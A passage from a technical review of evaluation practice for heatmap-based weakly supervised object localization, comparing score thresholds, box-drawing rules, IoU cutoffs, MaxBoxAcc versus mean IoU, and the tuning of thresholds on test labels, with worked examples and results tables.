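When each method uses its best threshold, LayerCAM beats CAM by 7.5 points. At high thresholds it falls below CAM, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, and its average is close to theirs.

The contrast probably comes from the choice of network layers, since combining layers seems to make a map more sensitive to a high threshold in both studies. *Region-CAM* describes LayerCAM maps that combine several layers. These layers respond strongly in different places, so only a few points keep a high value in the combined map. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues ran LayerCAM on the deepest layer alone, to treat all the existing methods alike, and they acknowledge that LayerCAM is not designed for this. Their own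 method shows a similar effect. When τ rises from 0.5 to 0.7 on the brain scans, the IoU of its two-layer version falls from 15.4% to 7.3%, while that of its single-layer version falls only from 14.9% to 11.3%.

### Orders that hold

Changing the threshold does not reorder two methods if the gap between their scores is large enough. In the skin-lesion study, XRAI's IoU is at least three times that of vanilla IG at all three thresholds. The ratio increases as τ rises because XRAI's IoU falls more slowly.

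Region-CAM is a similar case. In a separate ImageNet test with boxes and a VGG-16 network, it had the highest top-1 and top-5 localization scores at every threshold. Its top-1 score averaged 35.5% over the whole range, against 28.9% for Grad-CAM++, the next best. This is partly because Region-CAM groups pixels with similar network features and gives each pixel its group's average value. Groups based on the early layers follow the edges of objects, which improves the region at a good threshold. Averaging also evens out the values within an object, so less of the object disappears as τ rises.

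The order of the methods that score below Region-CAM probably changes with the threshold. The Region-CAM paper cites figures from earlier work that put LayerCAM ahead of Grad-CAM++ on top-1 localization, 47.2% to 45.4%. In the paper's own test, averaged over all thresholds, LayerCAM is behind, 27.3% to 28.9%. If the earlier figures are comparable, the two methods' curves of score against threshold must cross.

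The order of methods is most stable in a study of vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. In *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to locate a named finding in a microscope image of tissue. They made a heatmap from the attention weights that link the words for the finding to each patch of the image. For each of 500 examples, they kept a fixed share of the pixels with the highest values and compared this region with a box that pathologists had checked. The table gives pixel average precision, then mean IoU for five retained shares, all in per cent.

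| Model | Pixel average precision | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.5 | 21.1 | 23.0 | 19.7 | 16.6 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 41.5 | 20.8 | 21.3 | 18.8 | 16.5 | 14.6 |
| Patho-R1-7B | 34.1 | 15.8 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 14.1 | 13.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 28.4 | 11.8 | 13.7 | 14.1 | 13.4 | 12.6 |
| Quilt-LLaVA | 20.7 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 10.4 | 10.9 | 11.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 19.2 | 6.2 | 7.7 | 8.5 | 9.1 | 9.6 |

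The order of the methods is the same in all six columns. Zhang and colleagues express this with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of methods in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. (Its usual symbol is also τ, but it is unrelated to the score threshold.) It equals 1 for every pair of columns here. In the skin-lesion study, the correlation between the orders at τ = 0.3 and τ = 0.7 is 0.52.

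Every model's region has the same size here, so the differences in concentration that cause most of the swaps in the other studies don't affect the order. Zhang and colleagues chose the rule for that reason. The result therefore doesn't show that a sweep of τ would have left the order unchanged. Their sweep tests only whether one model ranks its top 5% of pixels well while another does better further down the ranking. It also compares models using a single heatmap method, whereas the other studies compare several methods on one model.

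The gaps between models also shrink as the region grows. The first and last models are 14.9 points apart when the region is 5% of the image and 5.1 points apart when it is 40%. Half of the boxes cover less than 4.8% of the image, and for a box of that size, even a perfect map that has to keep 40% of the pixels can't exceed an IoU of 12%. At 40%, the top two models are 0.1 points apart, so the agreement about first place means little.

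The sweep also left out the closest comparisons, where a different threshold would be most likely to change the order. Zhang and colleagues measured localization for ten models but varied the retained share for only six. At the standard setting of 20%, three of the four omitted models score within 0.3 points of a model in the sweep. For instance, PathGen-LLaVA averages 15.2% over the two parts of the test set, against 15.0% for Patho-R1-7B.

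## Drawing the box and deciding what counts as correct

Thresholding a heatmap gives a set of pixels. A benchmark based on boxes then needs a rule for drawing a box around those pixels and an IoU threshold δ at which the box counts as correct. Either choice can reverse a ranking even when the heatmaps and the score threshold τ stay the same.

### Three rules for drawing the box

A scorer can draw the box in at least three ways:

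- The all-pixel rule draws one tight box around every pixel above the threshold.
- The largest-component rule draws a tight box around the largest connected component and ignores the rest.
- The best-match rule draws a tight box around each component and grades the one that overlaps most with the annotated box.

If the pixels above τ form one connected region, the three rules give the same box. The boxes can differ when the pixels form separate regions, and the best rule then depends on whether the extra regions belong to the object.

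For example, suppose a 20 × 20 pixel image has an 8 × 8 object in its top left corner, and a heatmap highlights the whole object and a stray 2 × 2 patch in the bottom right corner. A box around all the highlighted pixels covers the entire image, so its IoU is 64/400, or 0.16. A box around only the largest connected component matches the object exactly, so its IoU is 1.0.

A second heatmap has no stray patch but misses the middle of the object. It highlights two strips, each 8 pixels high and 3 wide, with a gap of two columns between them. A box around all the highlighted pixels fits the object exactly, for an IoU of 1.0. A box around only one strip covers 24 of the object's 64 pixels, for an IoU of 0.375.

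| Heatmap | All pixels | Largest component | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole object and a stray patch | 0.16 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Object split into two strips | 1.0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

At δ = 0.5, the all-pixel rule passes only the split map, and the other two rules pass only the map with the stray patch.

The split map also shows how a box rule can make a score more sensitive to τ. Suppose the two middle columns have a value of 0.3 and the rest of the object has 0.6. At τ = 0.3, the object is in one piece and the largest-component box has an IoU of 1.0. At a slightly higher τ, the region loses only a quarter of its pixels, but the IoU of the box falls to 0.375.

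Coarse, smooth maps such as CAM's tend to leave only a few pieces. Gradient maps give every pixel its own value and can leave many pieces, so the choice of rule matters more for them.

Readers can't always tell which rule a paper used. Choe and colleagues write that localization methods draw a tight box around the thresholded mask. Taken literally, this is the all-pixel rule, but their original MaxBoxAcc used the largest component.

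### Credit for the best match

Choe and colleagues switched to the best-match rule in MaxBoxAccV2 because the largest-component rule is based on the assumption that the object is usually large. If a map highlights a 6 × 6 object and a separate 8 × 8 patch of background, the largest-component rule uses the box around the background, and the IoU is zero. The best-match rule uses the box around the object, which gives an IoU of 1.0.

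The drawback is that the scorer uses the true box to choose among the predictions, which someone with a new image and four highlighted regions can't do. The rule also doesn't penalize extra boxes, so a map with one correct region gets the same score as a map with that region and twenty others.

The best-match rule never scores lower than the largest-component rule on the same map at the same τ and δ, because the largest component is always one of the candidates. Maps that break into many components can gain the most from the best-match rule, because they produce more candidate boxes.

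Other scores penalize extra regions. *Affordance2Action* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested models that mark the parts of a scene a robot could use for a task, such as mug handles. One of its scores pairs each predicted region with at most one true region, gives zero to every missed or extra region, and averages the results. A prediction with one perfect region and three stray ones scores 0.25, whereas best-match scoring would give it 1.0.

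On scenes with several objects, their real-time model found 56.3% of the valid regions, against 53.3% for SAM3, a general segmentation model. But only 62.7% of the regions it proposed were correct, against 65.6% for SAM3. A best-match score does not count the extra false regions. These models output separate masks, but the same calculation would work on the connected components of a heatmap.

### Details in the evaluation code

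The evaluation code that Choe and colleagues released has separate settings for the box rule and the IoU thresholds. By default, it uses all the components and averages over three values of δ. Anyone with saved heatmaps could therefore measure the effect of each change on its own, but the published tables for MaxBoxAccV2 combine the two changes.

A public implementation of the box step with the same switch settles several details that a formula leaves open:

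- It ranks components by the area inside their outline, not by their number of pixels. A hollow 10 × 10 ring, one pixel wide, has 36 pixels but beats a solid 8 × 8 square with 64.
- In a tie, it takes whichever outline the image library lists first. This makes no difference for the two strips above, which have the same IoU. If the tie were between the object and a patch of background, the order of the list would decide between a perfect score and zero.
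- It traces the edges of holes as well as the outer edges of regions, so the best-match rule gets an additional candidate box for each hole.
- It rounds the map to 256 levels and keeps only pixels strictly above the cutoff, whereas the published definition also includes pixels equal to it.

These details should rarely matter for a large, smooth region, but they can matter for scattered maps and for anyone trying to reproduce a published score to a tenth of a point.

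### What a box leaves out

A tight box depends only on the outermost pixels of a region, so regions with different shapes can have the same box. Choe and colleagues treat box scores as a substitute for mask scores, which are more exact but require someone to outline every object.

The next table compares box IoU and mask IoU for the same 8 × 8 object, which fills its annotated box. Box IoU uses the largest-component rule to draw the predicted box. Mask IoU compares all the pixels above the threshold with all the object's pixels.

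| Pixels above the threshold | Box IoU | Mask IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Whole object and a stray 2 × 2 patch | 1.0 | 0.94 |
| Two strips with a gap | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Only a one-pixel frame along the object's edge | 1.0 | 0.44 |
| Whole object and an attached tail, 1 pixel high and 9 long | 0.47 | 0.88 |

The frame misses more than half of the object and still gets a perfect box. The map with the tail is nearly right, but nine extra pixels double the width of the box and make it fail at δ = 0.5. In *Weakly Supervised Object Localization via Transformer with Implicit Spatial Calibration*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022) note that the box can also become too large when high values spread past the edge of an object. Their method, SCM, includes a filter to suppress such values.

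Many objects don't fill their boxes. If a diagonal branch covers 40% of its annotated box, a map that highlights the entire box has a box IoU of 1.0 but a mask IoU of 0.4. Some papers avoid a box rule by comparing the thresholded map directly with the annotated box, but then a map that matched the branch exactly would have an IoU of only 0.4 and would fail at δ = 0.5.

Choe and colleagues' results on CUB suggest that the choice between boxes and masks also affects rankings. Averaged over three networks, HaS was 1.9 points ahead of CAM on MaxBoxAcc but 1.9 points behind on pixel average precision, which uses masks. Among the networks, ResNet50 gave CAM its best score on boxes (73.2, against 71.1 for VGG and 62.1 for InceptionV3) but its worst on masks (66.6, against 75.4 for VGG and 70.4 for InceptionV3).

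Boxes may be only part of the explanation. Pixel average precision also doesn't require choosing a threshold, and the two sets of scores may come from networks with different training settings.

### How strict the IoU threshold is

The limits given earlier for a square object at δ = 0.5 change with δ. In the table, the middle column is for a square box centred on the object, and the last column is for a box the same size as the object but shifted to one side.

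| δ | Side of the box, as a share of the object's | Largest sideways shift, as a share of the object's width |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 55% to 183% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 71% to 141% | 33% |
| 0.7 | 84% to 120% | 18% |

At δ = 0.3, a box with more than three times the object's area can pass, while at δ = 0.7, a box that is 20% too wide and 20% too tall narrowly fails.

Since different uses need different precision, MaxBoxAccV2 averages over all three values:

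MaxBoxAccV2 = (1/3) Σ_δ max over τ of BoxAccV2(τ, δ), for δ = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7

BoxAccV2 is box accuracy with the best-match rule. MaxBoxAccV2 takes the maximum over τ inside the sum over δ, so it can use a different τ for each δ. For example, suppose that at three increasing values of δ, a method's boxes pass on 90%, 60% and 20% of images with τ = 0.2, and on 80%, 65% and 40% with τ = 0.4. MaxBoxAccV2 averages the best figure for each δ (90, 65 and 40) to get 65. A person who has to pick one τ would get less than this published score, averaging 56.7 with τ = 0.2 or 61.7 with τ = 0.4.

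The set of δ values matters as much as the formula. *Pro2SAM* uses 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 but keeps the same name for the score. On CUB, the recent method SAT scores 86.0 with the standard values. Its success rate at 0.9 can't be higher than the 66.6% it reaches at 0.7, so it could score at most 75.1 with the stricter set on the same heatmaps.

### MaxBoxAcc and mean IoU

Another option is to report the average IoU without any δ. Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024) recommend this in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* because a pass-or-fail score ignores how far a box's IoU is above or below δ.

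The two kinds of score have a simple relationship. At a fixed τ, mean IoU is the success rate averaged over every δ from 0 to 1:

mean IoU = ∫₀¹ BoxAcc(τ, δ) dδ

This works because a box with an IoU of 0.6 passes at every δ up to 0.6 and fails at every δ above it, so it contributes 0.6 to the integral. MaxBoxAcc uses one point on the curve of success rate against δ, MaxBoxAccV2 uses three, and mean IoU is the area under the whole curve. This last equality is no longer exact when each score uses its own best τ. The scores can rank two methods differently if the methods' curves cross.

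The table shows some results from Murtaza and colleagues, who searched for new hyperparameters for eight methods. For these results, they chose both the hyperparameters and τ on the test images, so the scores are optimistic. NL-CCAM combines the heatmaps of several classes. SAT uses a vision transformer, as TS-CAM and SCM do, and adds a learned input for locating the object.

| Dataset and method | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.5 (MaxBoxAcc) | δ = 0.7 | Mean IoU |
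|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, CAM | 81.99 | 64.06 | 40.22 | 57.89 |
| ImageNet, HaS | 81.30 | 63.77 | 42.08 | 58.49 |
| ImageNet, SCM | 80.60 | 61.76 | 34.44 | 54.55 |
| ImageNet, NL-CCAM | 77.84 | 60.63 | 38.39 | 54.98 |
| CUB, TS-CAM | 99.22 | 90.19 | 55.31 | 69.78 |
| CUB, SAT | 99.37 | 92.14 | 66.63 | 73.67 |

On ImageNet, CAM scores higher than HaS on MaxBoxAcc but lower on mean IoU. The columns for δ show that this is because CAM more often finds roughly the right place, while HaS more often draws a tight box.

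CAM's lead of 0.29 points at δ = 0.5 is 29 images out of 10,000, so it could be due to chance. HaS's lead of 1.86 points at δ = 0.7 is harder to attribute to chance. When Murtaza and colleagues choose the settings on separate validation images, HaS still leads by 1.73 points at δ = 0.7, while CAM leads by only 0.02 at δ = 0.5. The data therefore support a HaS advantage in tight boxes better than a CAM advantage in rough ones.

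The curves for SCM and NL-CCAM cross more clearly. SCM is 2.8 points ahead at δ = 0.3 and 4.0 points behind at δ = 0.7. Its MaxBoxAcc is 1.1 points higher, but its mean IoU is 0.4 lower. Averaged over the three values of δ, the two are nearly equal, with 58.93 for SCM and 58.95 for NL-CCAM.

The eight methods still rank in mostly the same order on ImageNet under MaxBoxAcc and mean IoU. Of the 28 pairs of methods, three switch places, and in two of those the methods are within about a point of each other on both scores. In their supplement, Murtaza and colleagues describe the trends at different values of δ as consistent with MaxBoxAcc.

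On CUB, only HaS and ADL might switch order between MaxBoxAcc and mean IoU. ADL leads on MaxBoxAcc, 76.63 to 75.85. HaS has a mean IoU of 59.81, but the paper lists ADL's as 60.12 in one table and 59.12 in another. The lower figure is more likely, because the table that contains it repeats it for another selection rule that gives ADL the same MaxBoxAcc. If 59.12 is correct, HaS leads on mean IoU.

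Murtaza and colleagues use SAT to argue that MaxBoxAcc makes CUB look closer to solved than it is. SAT's boxes pass on 92.14% of the images, but its mean IoU is only 73.67%. The first number is a share of images and the second is an average overlap, so the 18-point gap between them doesn't measure exaggeration. If every box had an IoU of 0.74, for example, a MaxBoxAcc of 100% and a mean IoU of 74% would both be correct.

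Their conclusion is still sound, and the success rate at δ = 0.7 is better evidence for it. A third of SAT's boxes fail at that level. The stricter test also separates good methods more clearly. SAT leads TS-CAM by 0.15 points at δ = 0.3, by about 2 at δ = 0.5 and by more than 11 at δ = 0.7. Methods are hard to distinguish when δ is so low that they nearly always pass or so high that they nearly always fail.

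Mean IoU also loses information. Suppose one method draws a perfect box on half of the images and misses the object completely on the rest, while another has an IoU of exactly 0.5 on every image. Both have a mean IoU of 0.5, but the first method's success rate is 50% at both δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.7, while the second's falls from 100% to 0%. Reporting the success rate at several values of δ alongside the mean IoU would show the difference.

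The three-threshold scores in the supplement are called MaxBoxAccV2, but their values at δ = 0.5 are identical to the paper's MaxBoxAcc scores. Both sets of scores therefore seem to use the same box rule, although the original definitions of the two metrics use different ones.

### The best τ depends on the overlap measure

The choice of overlap measure also affects which score threshold looks best. Liu and colleagues trained UAD, which predicts a heatmap of where a robot should act, and compared its thresholded maps with masks at six values of τ. They fitted no boxes, so the differences in the best threshold come only from how they summarized the overlap.

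They used four measures, all reported as percentages. Mean IoU gives every image equal weight. Pooled IoU divides the total shared area across all images by the total combined area, so large regions count for more. The other two are the share of predictions with an IoU of at least 0.5, and the average of that share over ten cutoffs from 0.5 to 0.95.

| Measure | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.2 | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.7 | τ = 0.9 |
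|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean IoU | **28.45** | 28.23 | 27.70 | 25.76 | 22.27 | 15.77 |
| Pooled IoU | 36.39 | **36.71** | 36.43 | 34.66 | 31.33 | 23.96 |
| IoU of at least 0.5 | **28.22** | 27.18 | 26.83 | 24.74 | 18.82 | 14.63 |
| Average over cutoffs from 0.5 to 0.95 | 10.03 | 10.77 | **11.01** | 10.52 | 8.71 | 5.44 |

The best τ is 0.1 for mean IoU, 0.2 for pooled IoU and 0.3 for the average over strict cutoffs. This may be because a low threshold recovers some overlap on images where the map is weak, but adds background around regions that were already good. Mean IoU counts the recovered overlap even when it is small, while the strict average counts only predictions with an IoU of at least 0.5.

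The evidence for the exact values is weak. The best results for two measures are at the lowest threshold tried, so a lower one might do better. The differences between 0.1 and 0.3 are at most 1.4 points. Liu and colleagues also note that their records for these early runs don't include which images they used for evaluation or how they combined random seeds.

In their main comparison, Liu and colleagues set UAD's threshold to 0.1, the best value for mean IoU. That choice lowers UAD's strict average to about a tenth below its best in the sweep. UAD would rank last even with its best score, because the next method scores 35.10 on that measure. But if two methods were a point apart, choosing the threshold for one measure and reporting another could determine which ranks higher.

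## Tuning the threshold on labelled images

Liu and colleagues needed masks to find the best τ for each overlap measure, because any search for a good threshold requires some images on which a person has marked the object. If the researcher then evaluates the method against the same marks, the threshold is an oracle threshold, which nobody could know when applying the method to a new, unlabelled image.

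### Four practices

The easiest way to tune the threshold is to judge a few images by eye. *Hide-and-Seek* sets it at 20% of the maximum for AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and 30% for GoogLeNet, values chosen by looking at a few results on training images. This does not inflate the score, because it uses no test images. But other researchers can't repeat the choice, and anyone who checks whether a box fits an object is already using localization information.

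Another practice is to tune τ on a separate labelled set. *Learning Interpretable Features via Adversarially Robust Optimization* used 880 chest X-rays with boxes around eight kinds of finding. With five-fold cross-validation, it chose a threshold for each finding on a fifth of these images. That is 176 images, or about 22 per finding, so each threshold is a rough estimate. The paper also reimplemented an earlier method and tuned its thresholds the same way, which makes the comparison between the two methods fair.

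Many published scores instead use one τ chosen on the test labels. MaxBoxAcc does this by definition. The same labels can also influence the choice of network. Bai and colleagues measured GT-known localization after every pass over the training data, using the same images they reported scores on, and kept the best-scoring version of the network.

A researcher can also choose a separate τ for each test image from that image's own label. This inflates scores the most, as the following inequality shows for mean IoU:

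(1/N) Σₙ max_τ IoUₙ(τ) ≥ max_τ (1/N) Σₙ IoUₙ(τ) ≥ (1/N) Σₙ IoUₙ(τ′)

The left side uses the best threshold for each of the N images, the middle uses the best shared threshold, and the right side uses a threshold τ′ chosen on other images. A shared τ is fitted to the whole test set, so it can't adapt to individual images. With a separate τ for each image, the number of fitted values grows with the test set, so adding images does not reduce the advantage of tuning.

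For example, suppose a method ignores the picture and always produces the same blob in the middle of a 10 × 10 image. Depending on τ, the blob becomes a centred square with sides of 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 pixels. Three test images contain centred square objects of different sizes. The table gives the IoU for each.

| How τ is chosen | 4 × 4 object | 6 × 6 object | 8 × 8 object | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
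| For each image, from its own label | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One τ, the best for these three images | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| One τ from other images, where most objects were 8 × 8 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Tuning τ separately for each image gives a perfect score to a map that contains no information about the image, because the label supplies the object's size.

Per-image tuning can also hide differences between methods. In the earlier four-image example, method P had a MaxBoxAcc of 75% because no single threshold worked for all of its maps, while method Q had 100%. If each image had its own τ, both would score 100%.

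### A threshold for each brain scan

Nguezet, Fute and colleagues (2026) tuned thresholds this way in *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning*. They trained networks to distinguish three kinds of brain tumour, using a collection of 4,834 MRI scans with tumour masks. They made heatmaps with Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and ScoreCAM, a variant that needs no gradients.

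For each test scan and each heatmap method, they tried cutoffs from the 70th to the 97th percentile of the map. They kept the one whose region had the highest Dice score when compared with the scan's true mask. Dice is another measure of overlap:

Dice = 2 × shared area / (area of the region + area of the mask)

On a single image, Dice equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the percentile with the best Dice also has the best IoU. After the percentile was chosen, connected components of fewer than 50 pixels were removed and small gaps were filled.

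The chosen percentiles ranged from 71 to 96, so the initial region covered between 4% and 29% of the scan. Nobody would know which percentile to use on a new scan.

| Heatmap method | Mean Dice | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.384 | 0.259 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.248 | 0.157 |
| ScoreCAM | 0.236 | 0.155 |

These figures are best read as approximate upper limits. Even with the best cutoff for each scan, Grad-CAM++ reached an average IoU of only 0.259, and a better rule for choosing percentiles within the tested range could hardly improve on that. The limit is only approximate because the clean-up came after the search, and because tumours that cover less than 3% of a scan would need a higher percentile than any tested. Grad-CAM++ leads clearly on best-case regions, but the results don't show which method would lead at a cutoff that a hospital could set in advance.

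Nguezet and colleagues recommend segmenting tumours from heatmaps where masks are scarce, because this approach needs no extra training data for segmentation. But their procedure needs a mask for every scan, including the test scans, and they also trained their classifiers to predict the masks as a second task. Later stages of their system match the thresholded region to a brain atlas and pass the names of the affected areas to a language model, which writes a report. For a new patient without a mask, the system would need another way to set the cutoff before running those stages, and the published overlap scores don't measure how well that would work.

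### The case that some labels are unavoidable

Choe and colleagues argue that localization from class labels alone is ill-posed, meaning the labels do not contain enough information to determine where the object is. In their duck example, described earlier, even a perfectly accurate map of the evidence ranks water above the duck's feet.

Their proof makes strong assumptions, most of which favour the method:

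- Every patch of an image shows one cue from a finite list, such as head, feet, water or sky.
- Each cue always belongs to the object or always belongs to the background.
- The heatmap gives each patch the exact probability that the image has the class label, given the patch's cue.
- Exact ties between cues have no effect.

Under these assumptions, a single threshold can label every patch correctly if and only if the following ratio is at least 1 for every pair of an object cue and a background cue:

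α = p(duck | object cue) / p(duck | background cue)

If the ratio is never below 1, the lowest-scoring object cue scores at least as high as the highest-scoring background cue, so a threshold at that boundary separates the two groups. Conversely, if some threshold τ separates them, every object cue scores at least τ and every background cue scores less than τ, so no ratio can be below 1.

The assumptions fit the duck example poorly. If a cue always belongs to a duck, and every picture with a duck has the label "duck", then p(duck | cue) is 1 and the condition always holds. Feet can score lower than water only if similar feet also appear in pictures without the label. This could happen because geese have webbed feet too, or because a picture with a duck has some other label. Both are plausible in real datasets, but neither fits the strict version of the problem.

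Bayes' rule shows what the ratio depends on:

α = [p(feet | duck) / p(water | duck)] ÷ [p(feet) / p(water)]

Suppose half of all patches come from duck pictures. Water makes up 30% of the patches in duck pictures and 20% in other pictures. Webbed feet make up 2% and 3%, respectively. The probability of "duck" is 0.30/0.50 = 0.6 for water and 0.02/0.05 = 0.4 for feet, so α is 0.67 and no threshold works. Now suppose the researcher replaces some of the other pictures with pictures of empty lakes, so that water makes up 60% of their patches and feet still make up 3%. The probability for water falls to 0.30/0.90 = 0.33, and α rises to 1.2.

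Duck pictures still contain fifteen times as much water as feet, but water is no longer distinctive of them. Choe and colleagues themselves suggest adding such background images. This partly weakens the claim that localization labels are unavoidable, since the added images need only class labels.

The proof also gives no reason to tune τ on labelled images. When α is below 1, no value of τ separates object from background, so labels can't help find one. A simpler argument for labels applies when separation is possible. Maps A and B from the first worked example can each be thresholded to separate the object perfectly, but no single threshold works for both. Both maps have the same class label, so it can't be used to set the threshold for each map.

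### A held-out set and what else it can do

Choe and colleagues propose giving every method the same small set of localization labels. They divide each dataset into three parts: training images with class labels only, a held-out set with boxes or masks, and a test set for the final score.

| Dataset | Source of the held-out images | Number | Images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2, a later collection for the same classes | 10,000 | 10 |
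| CUB | Flickr | 1,000 | about 5 |
| OpenImages | the dataset's own validation images | 2,500 | 25 |

They drew 18,532 boxes for the ImageNet set. For CUB, they drew the boxes by hand but produced the masks with a segmentation model already trained on labelled birds.

Researchers may use the held-out images for any purpose, including training, but may not check several versions of a model against the test images. The one inconsistency is that MaxBoxAcc and its revision still choose the threshold τ on the test images, although the protocol keeps test labels from influencing most other settings.

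To check whether settings chosen on the held-out images also suit the test images, they ranked each method's 30 hyperparameter trials on both sets. Kendall's rank correlation between the two rankings was at least 0.867 for every combination of method, network and dataset, which means that at least 93% of pairs of trials kept their order. But the trials included very poor settings, which are easy to tell apart from good ones, so the high correlation is weaker evidence that the held-out set can distinguish two nearly equal settings.

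Anyone who has these labels can also train a localizer on them directly. Choe and colleagues tested this with a few-shot baseline, a network that learns from a few labelled examples per class. It predicts whether each pixel belongs to the main object. For ImageNet and CUB, where the labels were boxes, they treated every pixel inside a box as part of the object. They used a fifth of the held-out images to choose the baseline's hyperparameters, then trained it on all the held-out images.

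| Dataset | CAM | Few-shot baseline |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 62.4 | 65.6 |
| CUB | 70.8 | 85.0 |
| OpenImages | 60.5 | 66.4 |
| Average | 64.5 | 72.3 |

The baseline beats the best weakly supervised method in eight of the nine combinations of network and dataset. The exception is VGG on CUB, where ADL scores 77.3 and the baseline 76.6. With ResNet50, one labelled image per class is enough for the baseline to beat CAM on CUB and OpenImages, and three are enough on ImageNet.

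CUB exaggerates the benefit because all of its classes are birds, so one image per class gives the network 200 examples of essentially the same kind of object. The baseline finds the main object without using its class, which works on these benchmarks but wouldn't identify the duck in a picture of a duck and a dog. It also doesn't explain a classifier's decision. For locating objects, though, its results show that tuning CAM is often a poor use of existing boxes.

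### Replacing hand-drawn boxes with pseudo-boxes

Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024) agree that boxes are better used for training. In *Realistic Model Selection for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, an earlier version of the paper that recommends mean IoU, they object to labelling a held-out set for that reason and because ten images per class means 10,000 images for ImageNet. Medical images would also need experts to label them. Murtaza and colleagues instead propose keeping the held-out images but generating pseudo-boxes for them automatically.

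They tried three sources of boxes. Selective Search merges small patches that look alike into larger regions and needs no training. A region proposal network (RPN) learns from human-drawn boxes to find objects of any class. CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text, can produce a heatmap for a named class.

Selective Search and RPN propose many boxes per image, so Murtaza and colleagues narrow them down in three steps:

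1. Keep the top 20% of boxes, using RPN's own score for how likely a box is to contain an object, or a classifier's score for Selective Search.
2. Keep the boxes that contain the peak of a CAM heatmap from a classifier trained on class labels.
3. Take the remaining box with the highest score.

The second step is fairly safe, because the peak fell inside the true box on 98.7% of the held-out CUB images and 88.1% of the held-out ImageNet images. For CLIP, they threshold the heatmap with Otsu's method and draw a box around the largest component. The table gives the mean IoU between the pseudo-boxes and the true boxes, in per cent.

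| Source | CUB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Selective Search | 40.0 | 45.1 |
| RPN | 71.2 | 61.1 |
| CLIP | 68.8 | 64.4 |

RPN doesn't avoid human-drawn boxes altogether. It relies on boxes from general datasets such as MS-COCO, which includes more than 3,000 labelled birds.

### Choosing a network and choosing a threshold

Murtaza and colleagues used each kind of label to select trained networks for eight localization methods. The next table gives MaxBoxAcc on CUB. Every column uses the best τ for the test images, so differences between columns come from how they selected the network.

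| Method | Class labels only | True boxes | RPN | CLIP | Selective Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 66.98 | 70.40 | 71.10 | 70.62 | 69.89 |
| HaS | 67.62 | 75.85 | 75.85 | 75.85 | 74.73 |
| ACoL | 66.62 | 74.64 | 74.64 | 75.37 | 74.14 |
| ADL | 67.82 | 76.63 | 76.63 | 76.06 | 74.99 |
| NL-CCAM | 64.15 | 65.58 | 65.58 | 65.22 | 45.97 |
| TS-CAM | 88.36 | 90.19 | 90.35 | 89.52 | 88.71 |
| SCM | 88.47 | 91.56 | 92.25 | 92.26 | 91.76 |
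| SAT | 79.70 | 92.14 | 92.45 | 91.45 | 92.23 |

Pseudo-boxes from RPN and CLIP give scores within a point of those from true boxes for all eight methods. Even the poor boxes from Selective Search lower scores by less than two points, except for NL-CCAM, which loses almost 20. On ImageNet the pseudo-boxes also work well in most cases, but SAT loses 3 points with RPN and NL-CCAM loses 8 with Selective Search.

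Selecting the network with class labels works less well and changes the ranking of methods. ADL's lead over CAM shrinks from 6.2 points with true boxes to 0.8 with class labels. SAT goes from 2.0 points ahead of TS-CAM to 8.7 points behind, and on ImageNet, TS-CAM goes from 2.7 points ahead of CAM to 5.1 behind. The likely reason is that localization and classification peak at different times in training. In an example with CAM on CUB, localization peaked early and then declined while classification kept improving, so the best classifier was a poor localizer. Some of the later methods' gains over CAM therefore depend on having boxes, or good substitutes for them, to decide which network to keep.

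Choosing τ requires better boxes than choosing a network does. When Murtaza and colleagues relied on Selective Search boxes and set τ without the test labels, CAM's score on CUB fell to 22.79. In the table above, CAM with Selective Search scores 69.89 with the best τ for the test images, so most of the loss probably comes from the threshold.

Pseudo-boxes that are consistently the wrong size would explain this. In map A, the object is the central 6 × 6 square. If its pseudo-box covers only the central 4 × 4 square, the threshold that matches the pseudo-box perfectly keeps 16 of the object's 36 pixels. The IoU is then 0.44, so the resulting box fails at δ = 0.5. Two networks could still rank in the right order against pseudo-boxes that are all too small, because the error affects both networks.

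A separate experiment with noisy boxes did not test for this problem. Murtaza and colleagues randomly resized, shifted and reshaped the true boxes at ten levels of noise, with up to 50% distortion, and ran 300 trials with CAM at each level. They could still select good networks with very noisy boxes. But the random changes made some boxes larger and others smaller, so the errors could partly cancel out. Errors from a proposal method that tends to miss the same parts of every bird would not cancel out in this way.

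The threshold may also explain most of CAM's drop on CUB when class labels are the only supervision. In the later version, CAM scores 32.99 in this setting, about 37 points below its result with true boxes. That score appears to use Otsu's method to set τ. With the best τ for the test images, CAM with class labels only scores 66.98 in the supplement, 3.4 points below the result with true boxes. If the two class-label scores come from similar networks, the threshold accounts for about 34 of the 37 points lost. The drop is therefore evidence that Otsu's method suits these CAM maps badly, but only weak evidence that selecting networks with class labels lowers the score.

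### Testing the defence of oracle thresholds

Choe and colleagues defend using the best τ on the test set as a way to compare heatmaps separately from the choice of threshold. On this view, MaxBoxAcc isn't meant to predict how a method will perform for someone who has to set τ in advance.

Murtaza and colleagues directly tested how much this distinction matters. For networks they selected with true boxes on the held-out images, they set τ on either the test images or the held-out images. The table gives the percentage of correct boxes on CUB at δ = 0.5.

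| Method | τ from the test images | τ from the held-out images | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADL | 75.83 | 72.73 | 3.10 |
| HaS | 75.49 | 74.68 | 0.81 |
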